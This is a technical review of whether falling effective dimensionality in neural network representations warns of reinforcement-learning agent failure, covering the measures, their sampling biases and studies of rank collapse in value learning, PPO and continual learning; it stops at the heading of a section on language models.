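# Shrinking effective dimensionality of internal representations as an early warning of agent failure

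## How effective dimensionality is measured and what a warning must do

Effective dimensionality measures how many independent directions a set of vectors uses, based on how evenly the vectors spread along them. In a neural network, these vectors are the internal representations, the lists of numbers the network computes between input and output, and they can spread over hundreds of directions or only a few. Some researchers hold that a fall in effective dimensionality, which they call contraction, warns that an AI agent is about to fail, either during training or in the middle of a task. Others doubt this. Scientists who study tipping points in complex systems look for a different sign, critical slowing down, and many deep learning researchers regard contraction as a normal and often useful part of learning. The dispute is hard to judge without deciding what to count, over which data, and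 how early and reliable a warning must be.

### Agents, activations and the covariance spectrum

An agent is a system in which a neural network chooses actions and its environment responds. The simplest case is reinforcement learning. In the standard scheme, described in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024), a rule called the policy gives each possible action a probability in each state, the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, with later rewards discounted. A robot controller fits this scheme too. Its states are camera images and joint angles, and its actions are motor commands. A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back to it as text.

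Each unit in a network outputs a number for a given input, called its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, also called the hidden state or the features. For N inputs and a layer with D units, the activation matrix has N rows and D columns, where each row is the vector for one input. Work on reinforcement learning often uses the penultimate layer, because the agent's estimate of the future reward from a state is a weighted sum of that layer's features. Two states with the same features therefore get the same value estimate, whatever the weights are.

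To count dimensions from this matrix, we subtract each column's mean and compute the covariance between every pair of columns. The resulting D × D covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, together called the covariance spectrum. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one of D perpendicular directions. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, describes the two extremes. The dimensionality is 1 when all the variables are perfectly correlated, because a single eigenvalue holds all the variance. It is D when the variables are uncorrelated and equally variable, because all the eigenvalues are then equal.

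Del Giudice also considers taking the spectrum from the correlation matrix, which gives every variable the same weight. This suits questionnaires with arbitrary scales better than it suits neural networks. Computing a correlation means dividing by each variable's standard deviation, which is almost zero for a dormant unit, one whose activation stays at or near zero on almost all inputs.

### The measures

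The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction with nonzero variance, so rounding error alone can change it. All the measures in use are softer versions of the rank.

The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly n. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it but increases the rank by one. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is 20, the 20 largest eigenvalues typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

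A second way of writing the ratio shows why anyone would expect it to react strongly. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, a neuroscience paper, expresses it through the variances and covariances of the single units. In the simplest case, where all D units have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation r, the formula reduces to

PR = D / (1 + (D − 1)r²)

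Weak correlation shared across a whole layer removes most of its effective dimensionality. In a layer of 512 units, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair lowers the participation ratio to 84, and a correlation of 0.3 lowers it to 11.

Effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, started from the singular values σₖ of a matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along each of its principal directions. They divided each by the sum, so that the shares pₖ add up to 1 like probabilities, and took the exponential of the entropy:

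effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

Roy and Vetterli illustrated effective rank on a 4 × 4 matrix with a correlation parameter ρ. The rank is 4 for every ρ between −1 and 1, but the effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 3.1 at 0.5 and about 1.5 at 0.9. They also proved that multiplying the matrix by a constant or rotating it does not change the effective rank. The measure therefore depends on the shape of the cloud of activations but not its size, so if all of a network's activations shrink by half, the effective rank stays the same.

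Many authors apply the same calculation to covariance eigenvalues, with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, and also call the result effective rank. Del Giudice recommends this version for general use. It gives a lower value than the singular-value version because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values of the centred activation matrix, and squaring increases the largest directions' share of the total.

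RankMe, in its original form, is the effective rank computed from the singular values of the activation matrix without subtracting the mean. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *RankMe* to choose between training settings for image networks that learn without labels, when no labelled data exist to test them on. Across 110 models and five training methods, a higher value generally went with better accuracy on later classification tasks. They describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they warn that the score should be used only to compare runs of the same method. Their evidence comes from networks that had finished training, so it supports using RankMe to judge a trained network but leaves open whether a change in the score gives early warning of anything. Because the mean is not subtracted, a large shared offset or a few very large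 activations can lower the score without any change in how the inputs differ.

Reinforcement learning has its own favourite, the threshold rank. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the smallest k for which the k largest singular values make up at least a share 1 − δ of the sum of all of them, with δ = 0.01:

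threshold rank = min k such that (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 1 − δ

This measure counts the components needed to reach 99% of the summed singular values. The survey by Klein and colleagues describes it as the number that explain 99% of the variance, a threshold that is much easier to reach with few directions.

Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, Σλᵢ / λ₁. It depends on the other eigenvalues only through their sum, and Del Giudice considers it too insensitive for most purposes.

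Del Giudice derives effective rank on eigenvalues, the participation ratio and stable rank from the Rényi entropy, whose order q sets how much weight the large eigenvalues get. Setting q = 1 gives effective rank, q = 2 gives the participation ratio, and q → ∞ gives stable rank. Kuznetsov, Butakov and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, place ordinary rank in the same family. On any one covariance spectrum, stable rank is therefore the lowest, followed by the participation ratio, effective rank and then rank.

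Local intrinsic dimension stands outside this family. It is the number of coordinates needed to move around on the surface where the data lie, near a given point. A thread that winds through a hundred directions has intrinsic dimension 1 everywhere, though its effective dimensionality may be in the dozens. The popular estimator TwoNN uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In one common version the estimate from N points is

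d = N / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

In a high-dimensional cloud, a point's two nearest neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms of the distance ratios are small and the estimated dimension d is large. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the true local dimension of synthetic data with moderate noise, because noise spreads points in every direction at small distances. Their corrected participation ratio, computed over the points inside a small ball, recovered the true dimension.

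### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four units and covariance eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, or 100/30 = 3.33. The effective rank on eigenvalues is the exponential of the entropy of their shares. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.280, so the effective rank is 3.60. A centred RankMe does the same calculation with the square roots of the eigenvalues, 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1, which are more even, so the result is higher, at 3.88.

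If the layer nearly collapses, its eigenvalues might be 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The total variance is the same, but 97% of it lies along one direction.

| Measure | Computed on | Eigenvalues 4, 3, 2, 1 | Eigenvalues 9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | eigenvalues | 2.50 | 1.03 |
| Participation ratio | eigenvalues | 3.33 | 1.06 |
| Effective rank | eigenvalues | 3.60 | 1.18 |
| RankMe, centred | singular values | 3.88 | 2.23 |
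| Threshold rank, δ = 0.01 | singular values | 4 | 4 |

The participation ratio falls by 68%, the centred RankMe by 43% and the threshold rank not at all. For the threshold rank to reach 1 here, each of the small eigenvalues would have to shrink to about 1/90,000 of the large one. Two laboratories studying the same layer could therefore disagree on whether it had contracted if one used the participation ratio and the other the threshold rank. The threshold rank can also drop sharply while the participation ratio barely changes, if directions with very little variance disappear completely. A report that "the rank fell" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure and the spectrum.

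### Over inputs or over time

The rows of the activation matrix can come from different inputs or from different moments in a single run. In the first case, researchers freeze the weights, run a fixed set of inputs through the network and compute the covariance across them. This covariance describes how well the network currently separates different inputs. In the second case, each row holds the activations at one moment, and the covariance describes how varied the network's activity was during the run.

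Neuroscientists have measured variation in neural activity both across stimuli and within single trials. *Predictions enable top-down pattern separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy*, a brain-imaging study of monkeys, computed the participation ratio across the pictures the animals saw. Because the number of pictures capped the ratio, the study compared it with the results of shuffling the data a thousand times. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* smoothed the firing of simultaneously recorded neurons and computed the covariance of their rates within single trials.

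In language models, effective dimensionality can likewise be measured within one prompt or across many. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compute prompt entropy from the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in one prompt, and dataset entropy from one averaged vector per prompt, across many prompts. Both use the eigenvalues of the uncentred activation matrix multiplied by its transpose, so the exponential of the entropy is an effective rank on eigenvalues. Low prompt entropy means that the tokens of one text have become redundant, while low dataset entropy means that the model separates different texts poorly. In principle, a model can have either without the other.

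An alarm that runs while an agent attempts a single task has to use the covariance over time, because the agent's weights normally stay fixed during the attempt and the covariance over a fixed set of test inputs therefore cannot change. But the covariance over time also changes for harmless reasons. A robot that stands still, or a language model that reads a long table of similar rows, has activations of low effective dimensionality with nothing wrong. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, makes a similar point about brains, where low dimensionality is probably to be expected because laboratory tasks and stimuli are so narrow. The same confusion arises during training if the inputs come from the agent's own recent experience. An agent that stays in one part of a game collects monotonous data, and the measured dimensionality drops even if the network could still separate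 a wider range of states. Storing a fixed set of inputs in advance and running it through every saved copy of the network removes that ambiguity.

The layer must also stay fixed. Chun and colleagues found that in Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, dimensionality across sentences rises towards the middle layers and then falls.

### Small samples and noise

With few inputs, all of these estimates have errors that can be large enough to hide a real contraction. After centring, 48 inputs give at most 47 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions the layer uses. The estimates are also biased downward, as Del Giudice explains, because the eigenvalues of a sample are more spread out than those of the population. The large ones are too large and the small ones too small, so the spectrum looks more uneven than it is. This bias is worst when the true spectrum is flat.

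The estimated participation ratio depends on the number of test inputs. If the activations are Gaussian and use 512 directions equally, the estimate is about 57 with 64 inputs, about 256 with 512 inputs, and about 465 with 5,120. A researcher who cut the number of test inputs between two checkpoints would therefore see a contraction that never took place. Small samples can also hide a real contraction. If the number of directions in use halves from 512 to 256, the estimate from 64 inputs falls only from 57 to 51.

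Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio, because independent noise in each unit adds a little variance in every direction. If a layer of 100 units has a signal with variance 1 in each of five directions, its participation ratio is exactly 5 without noise. Adding independent noise with variance 0.05 to every unit raises the ratio to about 17. A sensor that becomes noisier can therefore hide a contraction, and one that becomes less noisy can lower the ratio even when the signal's dimensionality hasn't changed.

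Chun and colleagues found the cause of the small-sample bias and removed most of it. The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages over products of activations from several inputs and several units. The usual estimate includes products in which the same input or unit occurs twice. These repeated factors are correlated, which biases the averages. The corrected estimator uses only products in which all the inputs differ and all the units differ, so it needs at least four inputs. The numerator and denominator are then each correct on average, but dividing one by the other leaves a small error, visible only with very few inputs or units. To correct for noise, they record the activations twice on the same inputs and multiply across the two recordings, so that independent noise cancels on average.

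They tested the estimator on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token's 4,096-component vector. With about 48 sentences, the usual estimate was well below the value for the full set, while the corrected one stayed close to it. The uncorrected estimate still preserved the broad pattern from layer to layer. It may therefore still be useful for a warning system, which depends more on changes than on levels, provided that the number of inputs stays fixed. For RankMe, Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images, which is enough for an accurate estimate but would take a lot of computation to repeat every few minutes of training.

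Measuring effective dimensionality over the course of a run makes the sampling problem worse, because consecutive steps resemble each other. A run of 500 steps may hold no more independent information than 50 separate inputs, and nobody can go back and collect more data from it.

### Three clocks of failure

"Failure" covers events that unfold at very different speeds.

During training, time is measured in weight updates. An agent's reward may drop and never recover, or the agent may lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes less able to learn from new data. Klein and colleagues define the loss of plasticity as the error of the used network minus that of a freshly initialised copy, after both are trained on the same new task. The loss can therefore go unnoticed while the agent stays on its current task. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025)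 argue that compressing features into few directions helps a network generalise on its present task but also steers it towards regions of weight space that ordinary gradient descent cannot leave. Such an agent performs well until the task changes. The failure can be defined as starting at either the compression or the change of task, and this choice can greatly lengthen or shorten the apparent warning time.

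A single task attempt is measured in actions or tokens, and the weights stay fixed throughout. The attempt might fail because, for example, a robot drops a cup or a language model keeps repeating a failing command. It may last seconds or hours, and an alarm has to come from the activations of that one run.

The slowest timescale spans generations of models. When developers repeatedly train new models on text or images produced by earlier ones, later models can lose the variety of the original data, which is called model collapse. This differs from representation collapse, in which representations inside one network contract so much that different inputs become hard to tell apart. For model collapse, the natural comparison is between successive models on the same inputs, and an alarm may be useful even if it takes days to compute.

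Evidence from one timescale does not automatically apply to another. The same formula measures a fall in dimensionality over a million training updates and a fall within forty steps of one task, but the two have different causes and call for different responses.

### What a warning must show

A warning has to come before the failure, and the interval between the two is the lead time. Even a tight correlation between low dimensionality and poor performance doesn't show that there is any lead time. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with agents that learned from stored data, for example, performance generally deteriorated as the threshold rank dropped and, in their words, "eventually collapses simultaneously with the rank collapse". This is strong evidence that rank and performance are linked, but it doesn't show that rank gives advance notice, since anyone watching the reward would learn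 of the trouble at the same moment. The lead time also has to be long enough for someone to act, by restoring an earlier copy of the network or handing the task to a person. Averaging shortens it, because a covariance over the last 200 steps still consists mostly of healthy activity when the trouble is 20 steps old.

A warning must be tested on successful runs as well as failing ones, because contraction before every failure predicts nothing if the successful runs contract too. A common summary is the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing run above a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 as chance. Even with a high AUC, most alarms can be false when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, an alarm that catches 90% of the failures and also goes off in 10% of the successful runs will go off 140 times, and 95 of those alarms will be false. False alarms should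 be counted per run rather than per check, because they accumulate: if each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a run with 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one.

Effective dimensionality must also improve on simpler warning signals. The reward, the training loss, the size of the gradients and the share of dormant units are easy to record, and an unusually long task attempt already suggests possible failure. If effective dimensionality adds nothing to these signals, its theoretical interest does not justify the extra computation.

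Finally, the threshold has to be fixed before the test, along with the measure, the layer, the inputs and the length of any time window. This is difficult. A study of agents trained on stored data, summarised by Klein and colleagues, found that the relation between threshold rank and performance depended on settings such as the learning rate and the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output). Only a collapse to a very small value at the end of training reliably identified poor agents. Such a cautious threshold transfers better between set-ups but may trigger too late, while a more sensitive one has to be tuned again for each set-up. Most of the danger comes from tuning after the fact. Twelve layers, five measures and four window lengths make 240 possible alarms, and on a few dozen recorded runs some of them will precede the failures by luck.

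## The case from reinforcement-learning agents

Much of the evidence that shrinking effective dimensionality warns of failure comes from reinforcement-learning agents. These agents have no fixed set of answers to learn, because each improvement in their behaviour leads to new situations and new estimates of what those situations are worth. They therefore need features that distinguish states they may later have to treat differently. If training compresses those features into fewer dimensions, an agent may still score well on what it has already learned while losing the ability to improve or recover. On this view, effective dimensionality falls before reward does.

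### Fitting moving targets

Many agents learn by estimating values. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action. With correct values, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest one. Nobody knows the correct values in advance, however, so the network has to learn from substitutes. One substitute is the Monte Carlo return, the sum of the discounted rewards that actually followed. A more common one is a target that comes partly from the network's own predictions, a method called bootstrapping. After action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

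y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The reward is an observation, but the second term is an estimate from an earlier copy of the same network. When the estimates change, the targets change too, and the network has to fit them again.

Kumar and colleagues measured threshold rank during this repeated fitting in value-learning agents trained on recorded experience from Atari video games, simulated robots and small grid mazes. In all three settings, the rank fell after an initial learning period. On Atari, the networks ended with only 20 to 100 active components in a layer of 512 units. Reward fell together with the rank.

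Several control experiments point to bootstrapping as the cause. The collapse still occurred with four times as much recorded data. It also occurred when the network was restarted from random weights before each round of fitting, which rules out damage that builds up in the weights over a long run. The rank no longer collapsed when Monte Carlo returns replaced the bootstrapped targets. In the grid mazes, where the correct values could be computed exactly, a network trained directly on those values kept a much higher rank.

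In the mazes, Kumar and colleagues also measured how well a weighted sum of the features could reproduce the correct values. The error rose steadily as the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the network could not predict the values at all. For agents that collected their own experience, more weight updates per step of play made the rank collapse earlier and lowered the reward.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns gradient descent itself, which they analyse in a deep linear network, one without activation functions. With N layers, each singular value σ of the feature matrix changes at a rate proportional to

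σ^(2 − 2/(N − 1))

multiplied by how strongly the gradient pulls in its direction. With three layers the exponent is 1, so under the same pull a singular value ten times larger grows ten times as fast. The large directions move further ahead and the threshold rank falls. This also happens when a network learns from fixed labels, and there it usually helps the network generalise.

Second, bootstrapping repeats the process. In a simplified model of training, the map from rewards to values after k rounds contains the sum I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1), where the matrix S combines the discount, the agent's movement between states and the smoothing from each round of fitting. A direction in which S has eigenvalue s therefore gets the weight (1 − s^k)/(1 − s). For example, directions with s = 0.9 and s = 0.1 both have weight 1 after one round. After ten rounds their weights are 6.5 and 1.1, and in the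 limit they are 10 and 1.1. The ratio between these weights grows with each round, towards a limit of 9.

The theory also suggests that effective dimensionality should start to shrink while the agent is doing well, as an early warning requires. Near the correct solution, the new targets almost equal the current predictions, so the rewards add no new directions to offset the ones that gradient descent removes. The proof, however, assumes that each round of training minimises the fitting error plus a penalty on rank. Kumar and colleagues call this a simplification, because nobody knows the exact form of gradient descent's bias towards low rank.

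Kumar and colleagues also tried to prevent the contraction by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. With recorded Atari data, the penalty improved the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard value-learning agent, on all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. It improved a stronger agent designed for recorded data on 11 of the 16, by a median of 14.1%. Among agents that collected their own experience, it raised the median performance of Rainbow, an improved DQN, by 20.6% but lowered that of DQN by 11.5%. They conclude that the penalty treats a symptom without removing the root cause.

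### Losing the capacity to learn

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested agents' ability to learn. They saved copies of an agent during training, trained each copy on the arbitrary new task of reproducing a randomly initialised network's outputs, and measured the error left after a fixed number of updates. For three kinds of value-learning agent, later copies did modestly worse in most of the Atari games tested. The same effect appeared without any agent when small networks had to fit 30 arbitrary targets in succession on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks with about a million parameters instead fitted later targets better than earlier ones.

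Lyle and colleagues tracked the features by dividing the activation matrix by the square root of the number of inputs and counting the singular values of the result that were above 0.01. Because this cutoff is fixed, the count falls when all the activations shrink by the same factor, but effective rank and the participation ratio do not change. The researchers chose this measure because features can vanish altogether in games where rewards are rare.

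An agent that has never received a reward can make its predictions correct by outputting zero everywhere. In a simplified model with many outputs, the feature matrix Φ then follows

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

where P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. All the features decay to zero, but at different speeds. With γ = 0.99, a pattern that is identical in every state decays at a rate of 0.01. A pattern that averages out to zero after a single step of play decays at a rate of 1, a hundred times faster. Most differences between states therefore disappear long before the features do, and the threshold rank tends to 1. Real networks carry a further risk. Their usual activation function, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever a unit's summed input is negative, so a feature that drifts towards zero can get stuck there.

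The experiments partly support this account. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, feature rank fell in several agents, and most severely in one with many outputs that all had to learn the same zero target. In games with frequent rewards, rank often rose early in training. But Rainbow's feature rank declined in most of the 57 Atari games after the first checkpoint, at 10 million frames. Rainbow plays many of those games well, so a decline in rank alone can't distinguish failing runs from sound ones.

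One run gives unusually direct evidence that a change in feature rank can come before a change in performance. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong that gave no negative reward when the opponent scored. In this run, the agent's features collapsed, and it learned to play only after their rank had recovered. However, the change was a recovery, not a failure, and this is a single run. The experiment saved copies of the agent every 10 million frames, so it cannot resolve a shorter interval between the two changes. The run also shows that an agent can sometimes leave a collapsed state through ordinary training.

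Across the games where Rainbow stayed below human level, runs with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, while runs with high rank tended to score more. Lyle and colleagues therefore consider a high enough rank necessary for progress but not sufficient. An agent with high feature rank can still explore badly or assign credit to the wrong actions, so high rank does not rule out failure.

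Their remedy adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to keep reproducing scaled-up versions of their initial values. This improved Rainbow's average performance over the 57 games, with a large gain in Montezuma's Revenge, but slowed learning in some games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the penultimate layer reduced or eliminated most of these slowdowns. Simply attaching the features of a random network did not help, which suggests that the remedy helps by changing how the earlier layers learn.

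### How PPO's safeguard fails

Unlike value learning, policy-gradient methods train an agent by adjusting its policy directly, making actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected and less probable if they led to less. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most popular of these methods, usually trains an actor, which outputs the probabilities, alongside a critic, which estimates the expected reward. PPO goes through each batch of experience several times, which could move the policy too far from the one that collected the data. To limit the change, PPO uses clipping, which stops a sample from contributing to the gradient once the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one exceeds 1 + ε for a good action or drops below 1 − ε for a bad one.

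In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) investigated why clipping sometimes fails to prevent sudden collapses. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using two activation functions for each robot, and ran each setting five times. They measured rank as the number of directions that hold 99% of the summed squared singular values. The actor's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and activation function.

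Performance collapsed in only three of the six games, so in at least two games the rank fell without a collapse within the training budget. It is unclear whether those count as false alarms. With longer training, the collapse occurred regardless of how many passes PPO made through each batch, and more passes only made it happen sooner. A falling rank may therefore have been an early sign of a failure that would have occurred after the experiment ended.

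The actor's features deteriorated gradually during training, before the reward collapsed, but the final drop in rank coincided with the collapse. Moalla and colleagues consider single-digit ranks dangerous on Atari, but an alarm set at that level would go off when the damage was already severe. They add that it is hard to distinguish a low rank that helps generalisation from one that merges different states, a difficulty that Gulcehre and colleagues had also acknowledged in 2022.

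The timing of the warning also depends on which network is monitored. In most environments, the critic's rank deteriorated only after the actor's performance had declined and rewards had become rarer, so monitoring the critic alone would have given a late warning. In Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, the critic's rank collapsed before the actor did.

Moalla and colleagues explain that clipping fails because it treats each state separately. It stops a state's own sample from pushing the policy further, but it doesn't stop updates from other states from changing the policy there. In the last layer, the gradient for a state is proportional to that state's feature vector, so every update for one state also moves another if their features are parallel, but not if they are perpendicular.

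The toy case has two states, x and y, each with a single feature, and two possible actions. Suppose the feature is 1 in x and 2 in y, both actions start with probability 0.5, the first action is good in both states, and the clipping parameter ε is 0.2. Clipping should stop the first action's probability at about 0.6. The probability reaches 0.6 in y first, and the sample from y stops contributing to the update. The sample from x keeps raising the probability in both states until it reaches 0.6 in x, and by then it is 0.69 in y. If the feature in y were 5, the probability there would reach 0.88. In both cases, the policy in y moves well beyond the limit even though clipping works as designed on each sample.

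The features degrade in a feedback loop. As they contract, the gradients of different states become more alike and clipping restrains the policy less. The policy then changes more abruptly, so the next batch of data differs more from the last, and fitting that batch degrades the features further. Eventually nearly all the units in the feature layer are inactive. The actor then outputs the same, almost uniform probabilities in every state, because only its constant bias terms still affect the output. By then it has also lost much of its ability to fit new targets, so further training does not restore it.

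The recorded ratios fell far below 1 − ε around the collapse, which supports the account near the end of the loop. But they showed no significant correlation with rank while the rank was high. Moalla and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. The causal evidence is weaker for the long decline that would give an early warning.

A penalty on changes in each unit's summed input between one policy and the next, added to break the loop, raised the actor's rank, reduced the number of dead units and eliminated the collapses in two Atari games, Phoenix and NameThisGame. Sharing layers between the actor and critic also prevented poor outcomes in these games, even though it kept the rank fairly low. In Gravitar, sharing made the rank collapse completely and ruined performance. A moderately low rank can therefore accompany a more stable agent, so it is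 difficult to choose a fixed rank that should trigger an alarm.

### Dormant units and long training

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) followed learning for much longer than usual. In one experiment, they trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged ant walk forwards. With constant friction between feet and floor, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, although nothing in its environment had changed. When the friction changed every 2 million steps, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

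During the constant-friction experiment, most of the network's units became dormant and its rank fell markedly. Dohare and colleagues call their measure stable rank, but their formula defines the threshold rank. They do not state whether rank or performance fell first. Their curves average 30 runs, which would obscure the order within any single run.

Long training can lower the rank of a layer's activations by making units dormant. When a ReLU unit's summed input is negative for every input to the network, the unit outputs zero and no gradient reaches its incoming weights. It then stays off unless changes in earlier layers revive it. Each dormant unit leaves a column of zeros in the activation matrix, so if 400 of a layer's 512 units are permanently at zero, the matrix has rank at most 112. If dormant units are the only cause of the lower rank, counting them takes less computation than computing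 a spectrum and gives much the same information.

The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the least-used units to random weights at a very low rate, about one unit every 200 updates in an image-classification experiment with a layer of 512 units. In the ant task, continual backpropagation combined with a mild penalty on large weights kept the rank high and few units dormant, and performance improved throughout the 50 million steps. This shows that the failure can be avoided, but not that low rank causes it, because the treatment changes dormancy, weight size and rank together.

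The size of the weights or of the units' inputs might give an earlier signal. Klein and colleagues class rank collapse and inactive units as pathologies, internal states that result from drivers such as changing data and frequent updates. In one sequence they propose, large prediction targets that keep changing cause large, unstable gradients, then the weights grow, and other damage follows. The PPO experiments fit this sequence, since the summed inputs to the actor's feature layer grew steadily in every game and robot task, and the decline in rank came later. Rank could still be useful, but it would have to outperform a simpler measurement that changes sooner.

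### One network for eight games

More recent work has found the same combination of symptoms in UniZero, a larger and quite different agent built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. UniZero learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through imagined futures before it acts. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single UniZero network on eight Atari games at once. It learned Pong quickly and stayed good at it, but its performance in Seaquest improved at first and then collapsed.

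A fall in effective rank, computed from singular values on batches of 256 sequences, "directly accompanied" the drop in performance. The share of dormant units and the size of the network's internal state rose sharply at the same time. As in the experiments with recorded data, rank and performance fell together, so the result does not show that rank falls first.

Pu and colleagues suggest that contraction begins when gradients from different games push the shared weights in opposing directions and partly cancel. The features shrink to a small set that serves no game very well. Many units become redundant and then dormant, while normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, amplify the few features that remain. This reverses the ReLU account, in which dormancy causes the contraction. Both could happen in one network, but they differ on whether effective dimensionality should fall before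 or after units become dormant.

The proposed solution replaces parts of the transformer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks of which only a few process each input, so different games can use different weights. On 26 games, the redesigned agent reached a mean score of 0.39 on a scale where 1 is human performance, compared with 0.31 for UniZero trained on all the games together. The redesign also limited dormancy and the size of the internal state. The published plot of effective rank covers only the original UniZero, so the evidence that the redesign works by preserving rank is indirect.

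### Why a network may not recover

Contraction slows learning, and it may also keep an agent from recovering when it meets new data. Joudaki and colleagues explain that some regions of weight space trap gradient descent because the gradient there always points along the region, whatever the next task is.

Permanently inactive units are trapped because no gradient reaches their incoming weights. Duplicate units can be trapped too. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same activation on every input and receive the same error signal, so gradient descent updates them identically and they remain duplicates. The pair is equivalent to one unit, even though both are active. Joudaki and colleagues prove that the trap also holds under looser conditions, in which individual weights differ but certain sums of them match. A count of dormant units would miss this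 redundancy, but a measure of effective dimensionality would detect it.

They tested the theory by widening a trained network with exact copies of its units. The copies stayed identical under both standard gradient descent and Adam, a widely used optimiser. In simple networks, adding noise of 1% of the gradient's size to a single update was enough to start an escape from the trap. Vision transformers also escaped after a small disturbance but did not move far. So although the traps are exact in theory, small disturbances often let networks escape them in practice, which may be how the Pong agent got out of its collapsed state.

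In a more natural experiment, four types of network learned 40 image-classification tasks in succession. Their performance declined while duplicate or inactive units appeared and effective rank fell. In another experiment, ordinary training on a changing prediction problem lowered the rank and raised the error for 2.5 million samples. Switching to continual backpropagation then reversed both trends. None of these networks was an agent, and the rank did not clearly fall before performance did in either experiment.

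The theory also suggests that a rising rank may not be a sign of health. Joudaki and colleagues show that activation functions separate correlated features better when many units are close to saturation, where their output hardly responds to changes in input. Training that favours diverse features can therefore push units towards the frozen state, and effective dimensionality might rise for a while as the network approaches a trap.

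### Curvature as a rival signal

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important spectrum is that of the loss's Hessian, not that of the features. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and each of its eigenvalues measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction of weight space. When most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, gradient descent has few directions in which it can make useful progress.

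In a simplified network with learning rate η, each update multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. After 500 updates, less than 1% of the error remains if ηλ is 0.01, but about 95% remains if ηλ is 0.0001. A network with a limited number of updates per task can therefore learn only the parts of the task that lie in directions with large eigenvalues.

Prakash and colleagues trained networks on a long sequence of image-classification tasks and computed the Hessian's eigenvalues at the start of each new task. At task 50, a standard network still had a broad range of positive eigenvalues. By task 300, most had collapsed towards zero and only a few isolated ones remained. They report that this collapse precedes the failure to learn, which is a stronger claim about order than most work on feature rank makes. However, the order is partly a result of the design, because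 they measured the eigenvalues at the start of a task and success at the end.

They view feature rank, inactive units and growing weights as facets of the same collapse. A common approximation connects rank to this collapse by treating each layer's curvature as a product of two matrices, one built from the activations entering the layer and the other from the error signals returning to it. If the activations lie mostly in a few directions, most eigenvalues of the product are small. Their remedy therefore combines a term that keeps the features' effective rank high with a penalty on large weights. It preserved the ability to learn in both image-classification and reinforcement-learning tasks.

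The same approximation implies that curvature can also collapse while the features remain varied, if the error signals lose their variety. An alarm based only on feature rank would miss that failure. However, computing curvature for a new task requires data from that task, so it can show that a network is unprepared only after the task has changed. Feature rank can be tracked while the agent is still doing its old task well.

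## The case from language models in training

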